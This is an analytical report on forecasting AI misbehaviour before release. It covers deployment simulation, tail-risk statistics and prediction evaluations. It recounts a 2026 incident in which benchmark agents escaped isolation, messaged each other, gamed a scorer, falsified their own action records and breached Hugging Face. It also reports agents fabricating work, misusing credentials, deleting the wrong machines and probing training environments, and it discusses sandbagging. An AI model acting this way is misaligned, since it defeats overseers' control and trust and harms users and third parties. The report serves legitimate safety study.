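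Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better in the categories that matter most, those whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It had a smaller error than the forecast of no change in 8 of these 11 categories, but in only 3 of the other 9. This result is of limited use to a developer, who doesn't know before release which rates will change. A forecast of no change is also bound to do badly on categories selected because their rates changed.

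In six of nine categories, the simulation did better than rates estimated from the hard prompts (p = 0.047). The researchers corrected an error in this analysis after seeing the outcomes, so they say the result should not count as confirmation.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. That is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one. But the forecast and the outcome are both counts of what the grader flagged. If the grader misses half of all invented tool results, both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while both are half the true rate.

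### Why some forecasts were far off

Calculator hacking is when a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that an audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before that release. This is encouraging, but it's only one case, and the behaviour is fairly common.

For GPT-5.4, the forecast of 1.7 was about 21 times too low. It was also wrong about the direction, since the real rate rose from GPT-5.2's 11.0 instead of falling. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

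A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users send the new model different prompts. To separate the two, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on openings from its own conversations. The full error is then the product of two ratios:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / rerun) × (rerun / real rate)

The forecast and the rerun use the same model and environment, so the ratio between them shows the effect of the changed prompts. The rerun and the real rate come from the same mix of prompts, so the ratio between them shows the effect of the environment. Suppose the forecast is 10 in 100,000, the rerun gives 12, and the real rate is 36. The changed prompts account for a factor of 1.2 and the environment for a factor of 3. The two errors can also cancel. If the forecast and the real rate were both 10 but the rerun gave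 20, the forecast would look perfect even though the changed prompts doubled the rate and the environment halved it.

In the study, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated replies with different software from the software that serves real users. They have since fixed this problem. If they are right, forecasts for later releases should be better, but that still needs checking.

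Changes in the prompts are harder to correct for because the developer can't sample conversations that haven't happened. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than it did between that model and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions. The researchers sampled conversations from long periods and now think the most recent ones would have been a better choice.

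A developer can estimate the error from the environment in advance by simulating the old model on its own conversations. For harassment, this gave a rate of 37.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.2, but the real rate was 56.0. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5, also well below the real rate of 63.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the simulated change (36.5/37.6) would have given a better forecast for GPT-5.4, about 54.

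The system card for GPT-5.6 describes a similar approach. OpenAI compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with one of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both would largely cancel. The comparison predicted about 30% fewer cases of misrepresenting completed work with GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI did not score its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much to compare them fairly with the real rates. Developers can score a forecast only if they keep the procedure stable, or rerun the old version, for long enough to check it.

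### What public conversations can replace

Outside researchers can run the same kind of simulation on public conversations, such as WildChat, a collection of about a million that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations and had three newer models write new final replies. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%.

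So public conversations can give a rough idea of which failures are common and some idea of which models are worse. A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), found that conversations from WildChat produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real-world rate, even though WildChat is older than the behaviour. The method can therefore reveal a new model's own faults, not just those of the models in the original conversations.

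Individual forecasts can still be badly wrong. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of them fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were largest in six categories that they associate with agents, including lying about tools, fabricating facts and misrepresenting completed work. They report that these errors were about 37 times those in the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all the dishonesty and evasion categories, unless a few extreme cases account for it. In any case, forecasts from public data were least accurate for the kinds of behaviour most relevant to broken tasks.

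The content of WildChat helps explain this. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Few involved long tasks with tools.

Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which may reveal that the model knew a claim was false. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for the dishonesty and evasion categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. This is unsurprising, because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

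### Why agents are harder to simulate

A chatbot's next reply often depends only on the conversation, but an agent may open files, query databases and contact other services hundreds of times. Each result depends on the state of those systems at that moment, and recreating all those states is often impractical. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast.

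OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees used Codex. They gave the simulator the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some services. The original record lets the simulator reproduce real faults, such as a lost connection. The researchers note that unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave.

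To check the realism, they showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of each session and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help and 49.5% when it had all four kinds, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge. In the later system cards for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and chose the simulated session about 42% of the time. Passing this test also doesn't prove that an agent will misbehave at the same rate in both settings.

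Some direct evidence supports the forecasts for agents. The simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol predicted an increase in serious misbehaviour compared with GPT-5.5. Serious misbehaviour here means actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI says it saw a similar-sized increase when it monitored employees' real use. In one case, a user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost.

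OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a fall of 53%. If the counts are treated as independent, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 69%. However, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol. It also showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% for the mix of models in the original sessions. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

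### Behaviour too rare to appear in the sample

If a failure never occurs in a simulation, the simulation can only put an upper limit on its rate. The 3/n rule for clean test runs, often called the rule of three, applies here too. If the grader finds no case in 100,000 randomly sampled conversations, the 95% upper limit is about 3 in 100,000. For a service with 10 million conversations a day, that limit is about 300 cases a day. In Astra's 54,218 tasks, the monitor found no case at its highest severity level, which covers misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan. By the same rule, the rate could still be as high as 5.5 in 100,000 tasks like these.

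These limits hold only if the grader catches every case. If it catches only half of them, the limit for 100,000 conversations doubles to 6 in 100,000.

The limit is also much weaker when applied only to broken tasks. Suppose 1% of the conversations contain a broken task and the model never invents a summary. The sample then has only 1,000 relevant cases, so the model might still invent a summary in up to 0.3% of broken tasks. If broken tasks later became ten times as common in real use, the old limit per conversation would no longer hold.

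Finding even one case of a very rare failure takes a very large sample. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. A developer would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures the probability that each prompt will produce a given behaviour, even when the behaviour never appears, which is possible because a language model assigns a probability to every piece of text it might write. The paper then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, to forecast how high this probability will be for the worst prompts in a much larger set.

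In a simplified example with invented numbers, the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing a dangerous instruction, and the worst of 10,000 prompts has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent halves, from 8 to 4, when the number of prompts grows by a factor of 100. If it halves again for the next factor of 100, the worst of a million prompts will have a 1 in 100 chance. A tester who only read the replies to the first 10,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

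Jones and colleagues tested whether they could forecast the share of prompts above a chosen probability when no prompt in the test set had reached it. They used the probability of informative keywords in this test because the probability of a complete reply tends to be tiny. They report that the forecasts were effective in all their settings. The results depended heavily on the assumed shape of the extremes. A log-normal curve slightly underestimated the probabilities for the worst prompts, and therefore drastically underestimated how often such prompts would occur.

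The method assumes the larger set contains more prompts of the same sort as the test set. If no test prompt included an unreadable file, the pattern among ordinary prompts gives little reason to trust a forecast for unreadable files.

Other researchers estimate rare outcomes for a single prompt more efficiently. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it, which produces harmful replies more often. They sample from the unsafe version and give each harmful reply a weight:

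weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful reply in 10 of 100 samples, and each of those replies is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. Weighting each harmful reply by 0.001 gives a total of 0.01, and dividing by the 100 samples gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model directly would take 10,000 attempts on average to produce one case. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using such estimates for individual prompts, obtained by a different method, as input to Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

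### Auditors that search for failures

Developers can also search for rare failures directly. OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power to look for ways to make a model misbehave. The agents change the task or its environment, watch what the model does, and adapt their next attempt. They create the situations they test, whereas the audit in a deployment simulation covers replies to a random sample of real prompts.

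In several of the failures, the task had broken down. Models used other people's credentials to finish a task and removed validation checks that were blocking progress. They also tried to escape a restricted environment to recover lost data, and fabricated replacement records without telling the user.

Like the blackmail study, this kind of search shows that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen. Suppose an auditor tries 2,000 versions of a task and gets the model to fabricate records in 40. A better auditor could raise that 2% without any change to the model. To estimate the rate in real use, the developer would have to work out what triggered the failure, count how often that trigger occurs in its logs, and test the model on a representative sample of such cases. A trigger such as a lost table with no backup may be common at one company and very rare at another.

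If a search finds nothing, the rule of three doesn't apply, because the auditor's attempts are not a random sample of real tasks. As with any clean assessment, the result is more reassuring when the detection rate is higher.

### Predicting test results in advance

In deployment simulation, the developer runs the new model and counts how often it misbehaves. This can produce a good forecast even if the developer doesn't understand why the model behaves as it does. In 2024, Chan proposed a way to test that understanding in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*. In his "prediction evaluation", the developer sees the results of some tests and has to predict the results of others without running them.

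In Chan's example, a regulator must approve certain high-risk models before release. The developer submits its own test results, and the regulator builds a more varied set of tests for the same category of task. The regulator describes these tests in detail to the developer, which must predict a yes-or-no result for each one in a monitored setting where it can't run them. Someone then runs the tests and compares the results with the predictions.

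Suppose the developer has shown that its summariser admits when a file is empty. The regulator prepares 20 further cases, such as a password-protected spreadsheet, a scan with every second page missing, and a link to a deleted page. For each case, the developer predicts whether the model will tell the user about the problem. Tossing a coin would get 10 right on average. It would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time:

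(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.02

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to get exactly 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 right. The probability of getting 14 or more right by chance is higher, about 6%, so 15 would be a reasonable pass mark.

Twenty predictions are too few to be fair to the developer, though. A developer that predicts such cases correctly 70% of the time would reach the pass mark of 15 in only about 42% of evaluations. With 100 predictions, the equivalent pass mark would be 59, and the same developer would almost always reach it.

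A coin toss may also be too low a standard. If the model reports the problem in 16 of the 20 cases, someone who knows nothing about the model can score 16 by answering "yes" every time. Deployment simulation had a similar problem with the forecast of no change. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a group of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size. The regulator could also include about equal numbers of cases with each result, as long as it doesn't tell the developer.

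The kind of mistake matters as well. Suppose another developer also gets 16 right, but correctly predicts all four failures and wrongly predicts four more. Its forecast would be more useful for safety than 20 "yes" answers, which miss every failure. Chan considers penalising predictions more heavily if they make a model seem safer than it is, but this would encourage developers to predict failure everywhere. If a missed failure loses five points and a false alarm loses one, always predicting success loses 20 points here, while always predicting failure loses only 16. He suggests marking the developer's reasoning too, or penalising developers that consistently overestimate the danger.

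Chan is unsure whether prediction evaluations are worth running. A developer that doubts its test results could simply run a wider range of tests. If the model behaves well in those too, the developer may have good reason to think it safe, even if some results were surprising. For the summariser, trying the 20 damaged files might take less work than organising a supervised prediction session. Prediction is more valuable for situations that nobody can test in advance, but nobody can check those predictions in advance either.

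He also suspects that developers' scores might not vary much. If all developers predict badly, that would be worth finding out once, but testing each of them separately would add little. It is unclear how much a developer should know about the tests. A developer that knew too much might predict the results without understanding how its model generalises, while one that knew too little would fail even if it understood its model well.

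## What the July 2026 Hugging Face breach shows about evaluation results

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software when several hundred of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described what happened in a technical report published on 26 August. On the same day, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For this investigation, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning.

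### What the test took for granted

The benchmark, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. Each of its 898 tasks names a program and a flaw. An agent that succeeds can retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, and submit it as proof. The instructions told the agents to use only the named flaw and said that any other approach would fail.

To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that block risky hacking in its products and gave some agents a much larger reasoning budget than customers get. Without the filters, safety depended on isolation. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they all installed software through the same internal service. The agents discovered that they could leave each other messages there, and they used weaknesses in the service to get online.

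The test also relied on the false assumptions that agents could solve the tasks in the intended way and that an agent with an unsolvable task would still follow the rules.

METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it. A rate measured on that model would be a poor guide to the released model's rate, even on the same tasks.

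### What the agents did

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Some began looking for ways to cheat, usually because their tasks were impossible. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they worked out how to calculate the flag for any task.

The agents could probably have submitted these flags and passed, because OpenAI's scorer, as METR understands it, did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts, so they spent the next few days trying to get past the check they expected. Some learned to falsify the record of their own actions, and at least 96 transcripts contain small tests of this. Others attacked Hugging Face. About 700 agents joined the attack, running their own commands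 on the company's servers, taking credentials and copying some private data.

The breach also casts doubt on the capability scores from these runs, since a correct flag didn't prove that the agent had built an attack. METR did not carefully investigate the agents' final submissions, so it is unclear how many passed by cheating.

The reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers to the benchmark, and OpenAI's technical report also says they tried to find the solutions online. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. METR had AI agents label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have more than one reason.

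| Reason for joining the attack | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two counts are too close to settle the question. When the labelling agents had to pick one main reason, they chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. METR did not check these labels in detail and says the two reasons were often hard to separate. The labelling agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, and METR cannot rule out that they misled it. But METR's conclusion fits the other evidence. Agents that could already calculate their flags had little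 need for an answer key, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

The agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules. METR sampled 10 to 30 transcripts and found many remarks to this effect, but no agent that concluded the attack was part of its task. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. In the full set of transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none tried. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. These agents had noticed that the task was broken, so being better at detecting broken tasks would not have stopped them.

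### Whether the tasks were impossible

Matter describes the tasks as "impossible under their configuration", but cites Gomez's study of coding agents rather than either incident report. According to both reports, impossible tasks helped cause the breach, but neither report supports Matter's description of those tasks.

METR calls a task impossible if nobody can attack the program through the named flaw. ExploitGym's developers did not intend to include such tasks, but it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is usable. They estimate that the named flaw is unusable in about 30% to 40% of the programs. On this account, most of the tasks were possible, and the fault lay in the benchmark's other tasks, not in how OpenAI configured them.

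OpenAI reports that no model has ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Some of these may just be very hard, so the number of impossible tasks could be even lower. But the developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the benchmark, or about 270 to 360 tasks, is impossible. If that estimate is right, models have at some point produced correct flags for at least 70 tasks that nobody can solve as intended, which could happen if the models got the flags in some other way. The estimate could also be too high.

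The unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. If OpenAI counted each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The impossibility of the task may not explain all of this. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board, and an agent may work longer on a task it can't solve.

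Matter's description better fits a training task from May. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents stored online, but it had no internet access, so the configuration really did make the task impossible.

### What people could have predicted

The agent with the spreadsheet searched at length for a solution and tried and failed to get online through the shared software service. Four days later, another agent needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note on the service asking others to upload it. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw the message board and instances of forbidden internet access.

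In late June, agents working on ExploitGym took administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to the benchmark, but the on-call team advised that the run could continue. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed the tests on 7 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have prompted an earlier response, but says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the message board was.

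By 7 July, OpenAI had direct evidence that agents on this benchmark would go outside their assigned scope, cooperate and attack the shared service. The repairs closed particular routes but left the impossible tasks in place. The main model had also been partly trained while the earlier message board was in use. Another attempt was predictable, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

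People outside OpenAI had weaker evidence. ImpossibleBench and other published work had already shown that agents often cheat on impossible tasks. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. This was enough to predict that some agents would cheat on ExploitGym. But the tests of impossible tasks mostly involved agents working alone, so they gave little reason to expect hundreds of agents to attack an outside company together. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her.

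Cyber capability scores could have helped with a different part of the forecast. Between them, models have produced correct flags for 700 of ExploitGym's tasks, although OpenAI reported this only after the breach. Agents that can attack so many programs might also be able to attack the software that isolates them, so a high score is a reason to doubt that the isolation would survive an attempt. Information about whether agents would make an attempt came from the incidents in May and June, not from the scores.

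After the breach, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning its models had written during training. In one training run that contributed to the main model, attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding systems had become more common over time. In one example, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent discovered that it had more access to its environment than intended, used this to change the time, and received a reward. Broken tasks in training may therefore have taught the model to look for forbidden ways round them. OpenAI already had records of this training, but by the time of the review it knew what to look for and had better search methods.

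A rate from separate test runs could also have understated the danger because the agents in July influenced one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way to contact others. With 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

Once one agent has found a method, others can use it without repeating the discovery. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the Hugging Face attack, more than 90% joined in. A test of agents working alone might correctly estimate how likely an agent is to find the method without showing how many others would then use it.

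### What testers measured afterwards

After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how often models compromise systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of its original level when the agents ran with Codex's instructions and surrounding software. So results on the same benchmark depend greatly on the instructions and software the tester gives the model. Codex also uses a separate model to review risky actions. OpenAI ran this reviewer on records from the breach and says it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI has an interest in both results, and neither measures how often agents meet such tasks in real use.

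The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that it had found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8% of runs, with a margin of error from about 4% to 15%. Some runs contained more than one action, so dividing actions by runs, which gives 16%, would overstate how many runs went wrong. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that, according to OpenAI, incidents involving the institute were separate from the breach. METR says that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, so that behaviour is not unique to OpenAI's research model.

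In September, The Next Web reported the institute's results for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, tested with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In a simulation, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This doesn't necessarily mean that Astra is more inclined to leave its assigned scope, because completing an attack also takes skill. Suppose both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, but Astra nearly always succeeded and Sol succeeded only a fifth of the time. Their rates of completed attacks would be close to 30% and 6%, even though they were equally inclined to attempt one. To separate inclination from skill, a tester would also have to count failed attempts.

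The comparison between the models also reversed in OpenAI's replay of its employees' programming tasks, where the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour less than half as often for Astra as for Sol. At the institute's rate of 29.2%, those 54,218 tasks would have produced almost 16,000 cases for Astra, but the monitor flagged 34. The two studies counted different things, and ordinary programming rarely gives an agent both the means and a reason to attack another system. The institute's result is more relevant to a company that uses agents for security testing, and the replay is more relevant to one that uses them for everyday programming.

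## Making release decisions and rules when capability results are the main evidence

People who decide whether to release a model, or who write rules about release, usually have more capability results than behavioural ones. Many policies therefore use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company's policy or a law requires extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys a system that reaches "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Systems that reach "Critical" capability also need them during development. There is a good case for deciding this way for some kinds of harm.

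### The case for relying on capability results

The inability argument holds that a system is safe because it could not cause the harm even if it tried. Suppose the harm requires the system to succeed at some task, such as breaking into a well-defended server. Then

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt) ≤ P(success | attempt)

The chance that an attempt succeeds sets an upper limit on the risk, because the chance of an attempt can't exceed 1. If at most 1 attempt in 100,000 would succeed, the chance of harm is at most 1 in 100,000 per opportunity, even if the model makes an attempt every time a task breaks down. The evaluator can rely on this limit without knowing how often the model would make an attempt, and no behavioural test offers a comparable guarantee.

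When someone uses a model to help make a biological weapon, that person supplies the intent, so it matters little whether the model would ever have started such a project itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets Californian and European rules, accordingly defines its tiers of biological and chemical risk by how much a model could help. A model reaches the second of the three tiers if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The model's readiness to refuse is still a useful safeguard, but a determined attacker will reword refused requests and split the work into innocent-looking steps.

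Capability scores are also relatively easy to audit. A second laboratory can rerun a test that has fixed questions and known answers, and will usually agree on the scores. Behaviour often has to be judged, and judges can disagree widely. Capabilities also tend to rise from one generation of models to the next, which gives regulators some time to prepare. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached. Estimating when a model will start ignoring its instructions would be much harder, because a change in training can make this more or less likely.

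### Where the case stops

The inability argument, that a model is safe because it can't carry out a harmful act, no longer applies once the model has the ability. Suppose two models would each succeed in 60% of their attempts at some harmful act, but one makes an attempt in 1 of 10,000 opportunities and the other in 1 of 10. Their rates of harm are 0.006% and 6%, a thousandfold difference that comes entirely from their behaviour. The capability result shows only that neither rate exceeds 60%.

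OpenAI reached this point in cybersecurity in 2026. In August, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company had determined its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold. From then on, any argument that Astra was safe had to rest on its safeguards and behaviour.

In many broken tasks, the model already has the ability to do damage. Any model that can summarise a real annual report can write a plausible summary of one it never received. An agent whose job includes deleting old virtual machines can delete the wrong ones. Removing these abilities would also stop the model from doing the work. The inability argument therefore can't rule out these failures at any level of capability, and a more capable model may write a more convincing invented summary.

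Even when a model seems to lack an ability, the testers may not have found the best it can do. Getting a model to perform as well as possible is called elicitation. OpenAI treats a one-time elicitation result as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in real use. The inability argument depends on an upper bound, so a low score supports it only if the testers tried hard enough to elicit the ability and left a safety margin.

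The number of attempts alone can change the result a good deal. Suppose a model solves a difficult laboratory problem in 20% of attempts. A user who can try five times and recognise a correct answer has about a 67% chance of getting one, if the attempts are independent:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists ways developers adapt their tests, including this five-attempt measure, known as pass@5, and giving the model better tools or further training. None of these fully deals with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. In 2025 OpenAI listed sandbagging as a research category and was still developing advanced evaluations for it.

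A result can also become out of date when somebody gives the model new tools or permissions. Suppose a summariser can only return text to its user, and the operator then connects it to an e-mail account. It can now e-mail a confidential report to a competitor, although neither the model nor its scores have changed. Policy documents call such opportunities for action "affordances". The Code of Practice asks companies to run lighter tests at chosen trigger points throughout a model's life, and lists affordances, users' access and the computing power available during use as possible triggers.

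The argument from misuse doesn't apply to broken tasks either. A clerk who uploads half a contract and asks for a summary has no harmful intent, so what happens depends largely on the model's own tendencies. A capability score is easy to audit, but the audit only confirms how well the model summarises complete contracts.

### Whether behavioural tests are good enough to use

A critic can reply that behavioural tests are too unstable to support a decision. Renaming a harmful tool greatly changed how often o4-mini chose it, and adding one sentence to the prompt greatly changed how often Claude Fable 5.2 took shortcuts. If a release depended on keeping those rates below 20%, a company could have made either model pass or fail by choosing the wording.

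Developers can also train a model to pass a test without making it behave as well in other situations, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the blackmail test. In November 2026, Business Standard reported that Anthropic had pointed out similar weaknesses in common safety tests. A model that refused every question about suicide could score well on a refusal test, although a person in distress may need a kind reply and directions to human help. Tests with a single prompt also miss models that refuse at first and give in after several follow-up questions. Anthropic recommends simulating whole conversations, failing the model if any reply is inappropriate, and using new test material, because a model may have seen published questions in training.

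These criticisms are convincing against a fixed pass mark on a published test. But the last problem also affects capability tests, and there are other ways to use behavioural results. Models' rankings can be much steadier than their rates, as in PropensityBench and OpenAI's comparison with real use. A rule that checks whether a new model does worse than the previous one on the same tests is therefore safer than one that checks whether its rate is below 20%.

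Testers can also vary the wording and report the full range of results. For o4-mini, reporting a range of 16% to 59%, depending on the tool's name, is informative because operators rarely know whether a model will treat the names of their tools as alarming.

A model may have recognised the test or mistaken it for a puzzle, so neither a good result nor a bad one is conclusive. But if an agent uses a colleague's password without permission in a test, the developer should have to explain, before releasing it, why that wouldn't happen in real use.

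### What the laws ask for

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", so capability helps determine which models are covered. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, these duties and those to notify the Commission and report incidents have applied since 2 August 2025.

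Companies can sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the Code requires companies to consider a model's propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, as well as its capabilities when they look for risks. They must also reassess their safety frameworks if a change in a model's capabilities or propensities is likely to change the risks materially.

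But the Code gives propensities a smaller role in deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, companies that use risk tiers must define them by what a model can do, and may also include what it tends to do. A company could therefore study how its model behaves when a permitted tool fails and still leave the results out of its tier definitions.

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the Code also requires companies to use test methods that minimise both weak elicitation and deception by the model during the test, and that match the model's expected use. The last condition helps with broken tasks, because a test of a document assistant that never includes a damaged file doesn't match the assistant's expected use very well.

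Outside evaluators must normally take part, but the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions, one for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator and one for models that are "similarly safe" to a model that already complies. The second depends partly on comparable benchmark performance. Models with nearly equal scores can behave very differently, so a regulator should not grant this exemption on equal scores alone.

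California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which OpenAI does through its Frontier Governance Framework. The law asks developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but lets them choose those thresholds. It also covers model behaviour. Developers must report incidents in which a model deceives them to get round their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which also concerns developers' safety frameworks and incident reports, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

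These laws are mainly about very large harms. OpenAI's framework for complying with them covers, for example, the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. An invented summary of an annual report could cost an investor a lot of money and still fall far below those thresholds. A company that buys an AI system for office work therefore has to put its own requirements for what the system does when a task breaks down into the contract.

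### What the companies' frameworks ask for

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares early policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three companies called for tests that elicit a model's full capabilities and set conditions for halting development or deployment if the safeguards were inadequate. They said only that they intended to explore outside oversight.

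OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework still describes most risks by what a model can do, including loss of control, the category closest to an agent exceeding its instructions. A model reaches the second tier of that category if it has roughly the impact of a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection. It reaches the third if it outperforms the best experts at most complex projects and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it has evaded human control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

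Under the framework, some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score on them does not establish that it has. OpenAI must also write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. A new permission or tool would be an obvious condition to include. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the older Preparedness Framework, with its High and Critical levels.

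One of Anthropic's risk reports assesses overall alignment separately from monitoring and security. It examines several ways a model could cause serious harm, such as underperforming on safety research, planting back doors in code, or copying itself out of the company and operating independently. Each requires both an ability and a tendency to use it, so a capability result could rule one out if the model lacked the ability, but could not show that a capable model would avoid it. The report also describes observations that could change its conclusions.

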